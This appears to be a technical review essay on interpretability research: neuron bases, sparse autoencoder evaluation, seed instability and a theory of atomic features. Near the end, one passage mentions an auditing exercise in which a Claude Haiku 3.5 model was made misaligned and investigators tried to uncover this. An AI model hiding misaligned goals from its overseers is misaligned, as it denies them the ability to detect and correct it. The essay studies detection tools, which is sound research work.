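*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) makes the technical case for reading neurons directly. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations to zero raised the prediction loss by 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a description of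 each neuron, and another model used it to distinguish texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing a deleted neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

Random text is an easy comparison because a rough idea of the topic is often enough to distinguish it. The simulation result is stronger because it concerns the model's behaviour, but it covers only strong activations. A 2.9 per cent rise in the loss may also be more serious than it sounds, because in the small VPD model, rises of about 0.4 and 5 per cent were equivalent to losing 18 and 73 per cent of the training compute.

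Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promoted the answer "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because the new test is whether a neuron's output is a single concept, and the "John" neuron passes it. The output is arguably closer to what the rest of the model receives, but explaining why the neuron is active still requires accounting for both inputs.

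In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results are practical and the neurons need no training, which suits some developers' changing priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved from decomposing models completely towards work likely to help with AI safety within 18 months.

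### Replies

The most detailed reply concerns sparsity. A LessWrong writer, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
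| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

An explanation of one token that has 286,000 parts is long, even if each part is clear. The Goodfire figure also left out an expert that is active on every token, and counting it raises the share kept from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer lowers the share needed to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. Inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether this holds for the model Goodfire used.

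testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results rest on. Neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary documents may behave differently on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts or patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. The same doubt applies to dictionaries, but it is more pressing for a claim that neurons are clean in general.

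Other studies still find that single neurons respond to several concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that this is true even of the neurons most strongly tied to one concept, although the activation strengths for different concepts overlap little. Reading only strong activations, as Tigges and colleagues mostly do, could therefore make a neuron look more specific than it is. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early vision model, principal components were easier to interpret than neurons and gave a more complete account of the network. That comparison may not carry over to modern language models if Cammarata is right that architecture caused much of this mixing of concepts. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva agree that single neurons often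 encode several concepts and that autoencoder latents often do poorly in causal tests, and they build features from groups of neurons instead.

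## Whether a lower loss means better features

Researchers who keep the dictionary usually compare training methods by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and they prefer the method with the lower curve. This assumes that if two dictionaries give equally sparse codes, the one with the lower error has atoms closer to the language model's features. The infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 that Gao and colleagues described is an extreme counterexample. Experiments are needed to determine whether the assumption holds for the dictionaries that people train in practice.

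### Measures other than reconstruction

Gao and colleagues scored their autoencoders in several other ways. For one, they collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on properties such as a text's language or sentiment. For each task they fitted a separate classifier to every latent and kept the best result, so an autoencoder scores well if it has one latent for each property.

They also tested whether latents have simple explanations. A program described each latent by short token patterns, with wildcards for tokens that made no difference, and they measured how often the patterns and the latent agreed. Testing a description on texts where the latent is inactive matters because a description that is too broad can otherwise score well. For example, an earlier scoring method gave a high score to the description "stop" for a unit that responded only to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop".

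A further test set one latent at a time to zero and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, at that position and later ones. If v is the list of these N changes, the measure is

(‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂)² / N

This measure equals 1/N if only one of the N scores changes and 1 if all change equally. Latents in GPT-2 small had much more specific effects than coordinates of the residual stream, with values of 0.10 to 0.14 compared with about 0.6.

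| Measure | Wider dictionary | More active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Better | Better |
| 61 classification tasks | Better | Better, then worse |
| Token-pattern explanations | Better | Worse |
| Specific effects on the output | Better | Better, then worse at k = 512 |

At a fixed k, widening the dictionary lowered the error and generally improved the latents. TopK, which reconstructs better than ReLU, also beat it on the classification tasks, and the GPT-4 autoencoders got better at those tasks throughout training, although training used no labels. These results support the usual assumption that a lower loss means better features. But the effect of k on the latents depends on which measure is used, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the classification tasks depend on people's ideas of which features are natural.

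### When the correct dictionary has the higher error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found a case where a dictionary with worse features had a lower loss. They generated activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features and 11 active on average. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every atom was a mixture of several features. This mixed dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. On the usual plot of error against L0, a method that found the true features would therefore look worse than one that mixed them.

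Mixing features lowers the error when L0 is too small because some active features then have no active latent, and another latent can reconstruct part of what is missing. Suppose two perpendicular features f1 and f2 have strength 1, and only one latent may be active. The first feature occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs and together with the second on another 40 per cent. Atoms aligned with the true features miss f2 whenever both occur, for an average error of 0.4. If the first atom instead points along 0.6·f1 + 0.4·f2, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 when f1 is alone but drops from 1 to 0.08 when both occur, so the average is 0.15. One atom along f1 and another along f1 + f2 would reduce the error to zero.

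Reconstruction error also causes the mixing of features that Chanin and colleagues found in narrow dictionaries, which they call hedging, whereas the sparsity term causes absorption. Narrowing the dictionary makes hedging worse and widening it makes absorption worse, so researchers can't avoid both by changing the width. A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging between weakly correlated features, but not when one feature occurred only with the other, because the latent that mixes them is then active no more often than the correct one.

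Features that rarely occur together also mix, with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Nearly every pair of topics rarely occurs together, and steering with such a latent would push the model in directions that may have no meaning in the model. They suspect this explains some of the disappointing results from steering.

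They also prove a more general result for TopK autoencoders with perpendicular features and no offsets. Start with the correct dictionary, and suppose that on a fraction P of inputs latent i is active and feature j is present, but latent j misses the cut. If atom i tilts slightly towards feature j, the average error changes at the rate

−2P · E[a_i a_j]

where E is the average over those inputs and a_i and a_j are the two features' strengths. Both strengths are positive, so the error falls, and the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. For TopK the condition holds whenever some input has more than k active features. Setting k to the true average is therefore not enough, because the number of active features varies between inputs.

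The theorem does not fully match the experiments. In a model with five features, uncorrelated features did not mix and anti-correlated ones mixed negatively, whereas the formula always favours positive mixing. The decoder's offset probably explains the difference. Chanin and colleagues found that the offset of a one-latent autoencoder learned the average contribution of the feature that had no latent. Once the offset supplies this average, a tilt helps only if the missing feature is correlated with latent i, so that it tends to be stronger or weaker than average when the latent is active.

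### Choosing L0

These results imply that some values of L0 are right and others wrong, although L0 is usually plotted as if it were a free choice. To find the right value without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. If atoms i and j are otherwise perpendicular but contain shares γ_i and γ_j of the same extra feature, their cosine similarity is γ_iγ_j instead of zero. Mixing features should therefore raise the average similarity. In the model with 50 features, the average was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value.

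They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers restricted to a few latents did best at about the same point. Most public autoencoders whose L0 they could find had an L0 below 100. If an L0 of about 200 is right, many of the atoms people have been inspecting are mixtures.

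The L0 of 200 is only a rough guide. On one layer of Gemma, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range above 200, so the measure is more useful for ruling out a low L0 than for choosing among high ones. On another layer, the similarity was lowest near 200 for BatchTopK but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU, although the activations were the same. The best L0 also depends on the width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the autoencoder only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 dropped to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were active on average. If a language model gives related features similar directions, the correct dictionary may not have the lowest similarity.

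The best L0 may also differ from latent to latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU, which has a threshold for each latent, degraded less than BatchTopK at high L0. When the right L0 is unknown, it is safer to start high. In the 50-feature model, an autoencoder whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

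### Random baselines

If learned directions are what make latents useful, an autoencoder with random directions should do much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three kinds of baseline to test this:

- In the frozen decoder, the atoms are random and fixed, and only the encoder and offsets train.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that detect each latent are random and fixed, while the atoms and thresholds train.
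- In the soft-frozen decoder, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B. The two middle columns show the accuracy of classifiers that use one or five latents. The last column is a score for changing one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without changing others.

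| | Explained variance | One latent | Five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Language models also described the soft-frozen latents nearly as well as the trained ones (scores of 0.88 versus 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on the standard tests do not show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They add that they are criticizing the tests, not sparse autoencoders themselves.

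That conclusion is fair, but their headline figures overstate the match because they use whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Trained autoencoders were significantly ahead in 21 of 30 comparisons with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing. They were ahead in all 30 on explained variance, so reconstruction separated learned directions from random ones most reliably.

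The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.02, so each atom can point towards a feature roughly 29 times as strongly as a random direction typically would. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature direction has almost no chance of lying within reach of any atom. This rules out a close match, but an atom can be useful without one. The fully frozen baselines are therefore more informative. They fell much further behind the trained autoencoder on explained variance and editing than the soft-frozen decoder did, but in the classification tests the frozen decoder came closer to the trained autoencoder than the soft-frozen one did.

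### Recovery when the features are known

Korznikov and colleagues also generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, even though all three explained around 70 per cent of the variance.

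When features occurred with unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. The designs therefore learned very different dictionaries despite having equal error and sparsity. TopK's success with equally common features shows that the data contained enough information to find them in that case.

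This test is unusually hard, however. Recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 100 dimensions by the earlier estimate of k·ln(n/k), or 200 with the constant seen in simulations. With only 100 available, many different codes fit each activation almost equally well, so a wrong dictionary can more easily reconstruct the data. TopK's advantage also did not appear on Gemma, where its frozen versions came close to the trained one.

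*SynthSAEBench* uses a less extreme model, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at a time. Many features form hierarchies in which a child occurs only with its parent, and others are correlated. The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, on the grounds that real dictionaries also have fewer latents than there are features. For each autoencoder design, the benchmark compares atoms with the true directions and checks whether each latent is active when its feature is present.

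Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents on both measures, with an F1 score of up to 0.88, but they reconstructed poorly. MP-SAE, which selects latents one at a time, reconstructed best but had poor latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally on every measure. Choosing an autoencoder from the usual reconstruction plot would therefore favor MP-SAE despite its poor latents. When the features had to share fewer dimensions, MP-SAE's reconstruction improved while its latents got worse. This is probably because it chooses each latent to remove as much of the remaining error as possible, and when features overlap more, more of the wrong latents happen to fit.

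Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same artificial model and got a different ranking. With k = 20, the order by reconstruction was also the order by recovery:

| Design | Explained variance | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Here lower error did mean better features, and Matryoshka ranked last instead of first. The scoring may explain part of the reversal. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the nearest atom to every true feature, whereas *SynthSAEBench* pairs atoms with features one to one and scores only the pairs, so a narrow dictionary is not penalized for the features it leaves out. Differences in training may matter too. Either way, a ranking on artificial data depends on choices that have no obvious right answer for a real model.

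### How far to trust the benchmarks

If reconstruction is an unreliable guide, researchers have to rely more on tests like those in SAEBench, which favoured Matryoshka autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, checked six of its measures of general quality and found that two failed badly. One, spurious correlation removal, trains a classifier on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents tied to gender. The other, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether related classifiers lose less accuracy.

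When these two tests removed 500 latents, scores got worse as the autoencoders trained. On artificial data, an autoencoder with perfect atoms and codes scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones, even at the standard setting of ten latents. These results weaken some of the evidence on training objectives. For instance, the drop in this score after Karvonen's fine-tuning may be due more to the test than to the fine-tuning.

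The best measure was a newer version of sparse probing, in which a classifier may use only a few latents. It draws on 113 datasets from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where the original version has five. Repeating each test on one autoencoder with new random seeds gave the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be chance:

| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
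|---|---|---|
| Newer sparse probing, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the original version of sparse probing. The gap of 0.03 between their trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder is smaller than the reliable difference, so some of the apparent match between trained and random directions may come from a noisy test. (They averaged three seeds, which helps, but Chanin measured the noise on a different autoencoder.)

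On artificial data, sparse probing accuracy agreed reasonably well with recovery of the true features, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. But probing accuracy saturates early. On the easiest tasks it exceeded 99 per cent for nearly every autoencoder, although the average similarity of their atoms to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in their number of levels, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, the best variant was different for each seed. Many papers on training methods claim improvements about as large as the differences between these variants. At this scale, researchers can measure reconstruction most precisely, but it can improve while the features get worse.

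### Comparison with linear classifiers

Researchers can also judge a dictionary by comparing it with simpler tools for the same job. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on autoencoder latents and compared them with ordinary logistic regression on the activations. According to Chanin's summary, the latents did worse, including when training examples were scarce, when labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. A dictionary of meaningful properties should help most in those conditions, because it narrows down what a classifier has to learn.

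*SynthSAEBench* reproduces the gap with known features. Logistic regression on the activations identified the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best autoencoder's latents. The activations clearly represented these features linearly, so the gap comes from the autoencoders. Raising L0 reduced missed cases but increased false positives, and no setting fixed both. Part of the gap may come from the encoder, because the codes that Barin-Pacela and colleagues solved for separately on each input did slightly better than the raw activations on Gemma 2 2B.

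Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that dictionaries are for finding properties that nobody thought to label, so comparing them with classifiers is the wrong test. Anyone with labelled examples of a property can train a classifier and doesn't need a dictionary. A latent with an F1 of 0.88 would be a poor detector of harmful requests, but it is good enough to show a researcher that the model represents something unexpected. The researcher can then collect examples and train a classifier.

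The reply is convincing within its scope, and it fits how people use these tools on models of proteins or chemistry, where few labels exist, but it does not make mixed latents acceptable. A person who reads a latent's top examples will see its main feature and miss the small shares of other features. Mixing therefore does limited harm to a first guess about what the latent represents, but much more harm to steering or to an explanation of how the model computes something.

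A second reply is that many failures come from poor settings rather than from the idea of a sparse dictionary. The 50-feature autoencoder learned every feature once its L0 was right, and most public autoencoders may have too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that Kantamneni and colleagues also found worse results at low L0. But correct settings were not enough for three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested. None of the designs in *SynthSAEBench* fully recovered its features either, although every feature was a straight direction. ConSDL recovered features almost perfectly in simulations, which suggests that these results are weaker evidence against sparse coding than against the usual way of training an encoder.

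The claim about discovery is harder to check, because a benchmark needs known answers and discovery is for cases without them. One solution is to hide something in a model and see which tools help an investigator find it. In the exercise with the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5, sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. That exercise used a single model and an AI agent as the investigator, so it is weak evidence about what a skilled person could find. But unlike reconstruction error or a set of labelled tasks, it tests the use that defenders of sparse autoencoders have in mind.

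## Whether there are fixed features to recover

Recovering a dictionary through sparse coding presupposes that the language model has a definite set of feature directions. If so, good training runs should agree on them. Otherwise, a dictionary is one of many reasonable ways to divide up the activations, though it could still be useful as a tool for discovery.

### Different seeds, different latents

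A simple check is to train the same autoencoder twice, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) did this with TopK autoencoders of 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both runs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents of the two runs one to one by cosine similarity, once for the encoder rows and once for the atoms. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42 per cent of the latents were shared. With about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, 30 per cent were shared.

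Adding more runs slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones were also interpretable, so any single run misses some interpretable latents. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description correctly identified which texts activated it 86.5 per cent of the time. The latent it was paired with in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words.

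The overlap shrank as the dictionary got wider and as k rose, and it grew with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Latents with counterparts in all eight other runs tended to activate most often, and those with none tended to activate least often, although some very frequent latents also had no counterpart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the latents likely to reappear in another run carry most of the information that reconstruction and the model's predictions depend on, so two runs can share much of that information even though most of their latents differ.

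### Splitting and composition

Changing the autoencoder's width also changes its latents, since broad latents can split into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a wider autoencoder, it split into three latents: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. All four latents are interpretable, and nothing about them shows which level of detail the model itself uses.

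Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this worry in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their dictionaries did well on uniqueness, since 94 per cent of latents had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. These dictionaries were ReLU autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small with an L1 penalty, a type that Paulo and Belrose also found more consistent.

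To test whether smaller dictionaries are complete, Leask and colleagues inserted single latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the new latent had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with an existing one, the reconstruction error usually rose, because both latents added the same information. If it had no close match, the error usually fell. Inserting every unmatched latent from a dictionary of 1,536 latents into one of 768 cut the error by almost 10 per cent. One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure", which the smaller dictionary had no latent for. Small dictionaries therefore leave things out, but the same result would occur with a fixed set of features if the small dictionary had too few latents to represent them all.

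The evidence on atomicity is more troubling, because some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they combine features instead of splitting them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do so with only one active. A sparsity penalty favours the nine as soon as the dictionary has room for them, even though the model has only six features.

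Leask and colleagues looked for such compositions by training a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of 49,152 atoms. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom from five candidates 73 per cent of the time. Many of the parts closely matched atoms in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents, and replacing them with those atoms made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

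Latents of a wide dictionary can be partly decomposed into latents of a narrow one, but this does not settle whether the wide latents are composites or real features of the language model. The parts explained 55 per cent of the variance in the wide latents' directions, leaving 45 per cent unexplained. The model could also have a real feature for Einstein whose direction leans towards its direction for scientists. The Einstein latent would then be correct, and the decomposition would describe how the model arranges related features. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an online post about the method, does not claim that the parts are the true fundamental units, and it allows that Einstein may be the better unit in some contexts.

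Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and using whichever suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

### Why training has many poor optima

Disagreement between runs does not prove that there is nothing to recover. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that true features exist and show how training can miss them anyway. They consider features so rare that two almost never occur together. The loss then splits into one term for each feature:

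L ≈ Σ_i M_i ‖g_i − W_dec σ(W_enc g_i)‖²

Here g_i is the direction of feature i, σ is the sparsity rule (such as ReLU or TopK), and the weight M_i depends on how often the feature occurs alone and how strong it is. The expression omits the offsets and any sparsity penalty.

For a fixed list of which features activate which latents, the loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed and in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, but not in both together. Each possible list has its own region of encoder weights. Tang and colleagues call this structure piecewise biconvex. Training can settle in a region where the list is wrong, with one latent responding to several features.

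Their smallest example has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with M_1 = M_2 = 1, and two latents. The first latent has the encoder row (1, 1) and the unnormalised atom (½, ½), so it is active with strength 1 on both features. The second latent is dead. The first latent reconstructs each feature as (½, ½), with a squared error of ½, so the total loss is 1. Changing only the decoder cannot lower the loss, because (½, ½) is the average of the two targets, and neither can changing only the encoder, because 1 is already the best strength for that atom. Changing both together for the first latent doesn't help either, since a single atom can reconstruct only one direction. Lowering the loss requires reviving the second latent, which receives no gradient.

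Tang and colleagues prove that a solution of this kind exists for every grouping of the features, with one group per latent, as long as some encoder can produce the grouping and at least one group has several features. There are more than 100,000 ways to group ten features. Some of the groupings they consider give one breed of dog its own latent and put all the other breeds in another, which resembles absorption.

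Even zero reconstruction loss does not guarantee that the autoencoder has recovered the features. It requires only that W_dec σ(W_enc g_i) = g_i for every feature, and with more latents than features these equations have many solutions. For the same two features, suppose three latents have encoder rows and atoms along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), scaled to length one. With a ReLU, the first two latents reconstruct (1, 0) exactly, and the first and third reconstruct (0, 1) exactly. Yet every atom is at least 45 degrees from both features. This solution uses two latents for each feature where one would do, so an L1 penalty or a k of 1 would rule it out, but a larger k would allow it.

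The theory explains how runs can diverge, but not how often they do. The approximation holds only when active features are extremely rare, whereas language models probably have many features active on a token. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that real features are also correlated. They do not prove where training ends, and gradient descent may escape a point where neither half of the autoencoder can improve alone, because that point may be a saddle. They found that resampling dead latents lowered the final loss of an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is consistent with the example. Their remedy, anchoring, keeps some latents near directions that the researcher already knows. On artificial data, it raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9 to 87.6 per cent.

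Seed instability is weak evidence against fixed features. Ordinary autoencoders missed many of the true atoms in the simulations of Choi and colleagues, and ConSDL's gains in consistency suggest that some of the disagreement on real models also comes from the training method. The dependence on width is harder to dismiss, because even a perfect solver would learn a single "blue square" feature under the wrong penalty.

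### The atomic theory

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, made the most developed case that fixed features exist. They turn the linear representation hypothesis into a postulate. There is a dictionary A of M atoms such that every activation is

x = Az

where z has no negative entries and at most K non-zero ones. A must also satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property: for some constant γ > 0, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries.

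Earlier theorems showed that A is unique among dictionaries with exactly M atoms and K of them active. Peng and colleagues let both numbers vary. Suppose another dictionary, with m atoms that meet the same condition, reconstructs every activation exactly using at most k atoms at a time. If the true codes are varied enough, then:

- k cannot be less than K.
- If m = M and k = K, the two dictionaries are identical apart from the order of their atoms.
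- If m < M, then k ≥ 2K.

The last line means that a smaller exact dictionary, even one with just one atom fewer, must sometimes use at least twice as many atoms to represent an input. There is therefore no gradual tradeoff between width and sparsity near the true dictionary.

"Varied enough" means that every set of K atoms must occur together, with strengths that do not all fall into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. This rules out the "blue square" dictionary. A single composite atom can reproduce only one ratio of blueness to squareness, so nine composites cannot reconstruct the data exactly once the ratio varies. If every blue square were equally blue and equally square, the theorem would not apply and the composites could do better. The condition is demanding. With K = 100, it also covers sets of 100 properties that no real text would combine.

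Peng and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, the person might coin the word "sidewalktree", which saves one word in the vocabulary and one in each description. But the person would then have to call a tree on its own a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". This requires two invented words, as many as "tree" and "sidewalk", and makes the description of a lone tree longer. The ordinary words are therefore better once trees and sidewalks also appear separately.

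### A growing list of common atoms

Real dictionaries are narrower than M and only approximate, so the uniqueness theorem says little about them directly. The recovery principle, the theorem that connects the postulate to trained autoencoders, deals with this case. Let p_i be the fraction of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all atoms except the m most common. Take any dictionary of width m, with K atoms active, whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It must contain a close match for every atom with

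p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass the test, starting with the most common. A wider dictionary thus recovers a longer prefix of the list of atoms ranked by frequency.

The guaranteed part can be small. If p_i is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as √m, so a dictionary 100 times wider is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many. In simulations, TopK autoencoders recovered far more than this. The theorem also assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, which fails for a parent and child. A second version covers such families, but it guarantees only latents that are active on the right inputs. The directions are no longer unique, because subtracting part of the parent's direction from the child's and raising the parent's strength to compensate leaves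 every activation the same.

Three predictions follow:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different data should share the atoms that are common in both datasets.
- Sufficiently wide dictionaries should contain both parents and children, so a parent that disappears through splitting should eventually return.

### The tests

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly so that a program can compare texts. They trained TopK autoencoders of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on about 90 million vectors, raising k from 32 to 128 as the width grew. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

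| Width | Matched in a second run, Gemini | Matched at every larger width, Gemini | Matched at every larger width, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) |

About 70 per cent of the latents at width 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. At the larger widths, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones. When Peng and colleagues instead compared latents by the correlation of their strengths, 60 to 66 per cent of those at width 4,096 persisted.

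To test the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of atoms matched across mixtures, compared with at most 15 per cent, and usually about 1 per cent, of principal components.

For the third, they used word prefixes, places and species, each of which has known parents and children. The best single latent for a category identified it most accurately, on average, at one of the two largest widths, and this held at every level of each hierarchy. Some parents did vanish and return. The table follows the latent for words starting with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries, and gives the share of words with each two-letter prefix that activated it:

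| Width | k | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", latents whose atoms are mixtures of the true atoms. Suppose that the model has features for "pet", "cat" and "dog". With one latent for these features, the dictionary learns a blend that is active for all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent is active for both animals. With three, it can learn a separate atom for each feature, provided that two latents can be active at once. Feature splitting would then be an intermediate stage as dictionaries grow, not a sign that the features have no fixed level of detail.

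### How much the two sides disagree

The measurements conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. As the width of the Gemini dictionaries grew, the share of atoms that a second run reproduced fell from 92 to 54 per cent, much like the decline that Paulo and Belrose saw. But the number of reproduced atoms rose from 470 to 17,856. Both trends would occur if wider dictionaries contained more common atoms and an even larger number of rare atoms that are reproduced less reliably. This would also explain why the latents that recur across seeds tend to be the common ones.

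The atomic theory does not easily explain why fewer latents persist for real embeddings than in simulations. In simulations from the paper that proposed the theory, where true atoms exist and k equals K, 94 to 96 per cent of latents persisted when there was no hierarchy, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for real embeddings at width 4,096. Persistence in the simulations was measured by the correlation of the latents' strengths, with a stricter threshold of 0.8. Imperfect training or a wrong k could account for the shortfall, but so could embeddings that are only partly made of atoms. For example, if many latents tile a feature manifold, no single latent has a natural position on it.

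### Embeddings and language model layers

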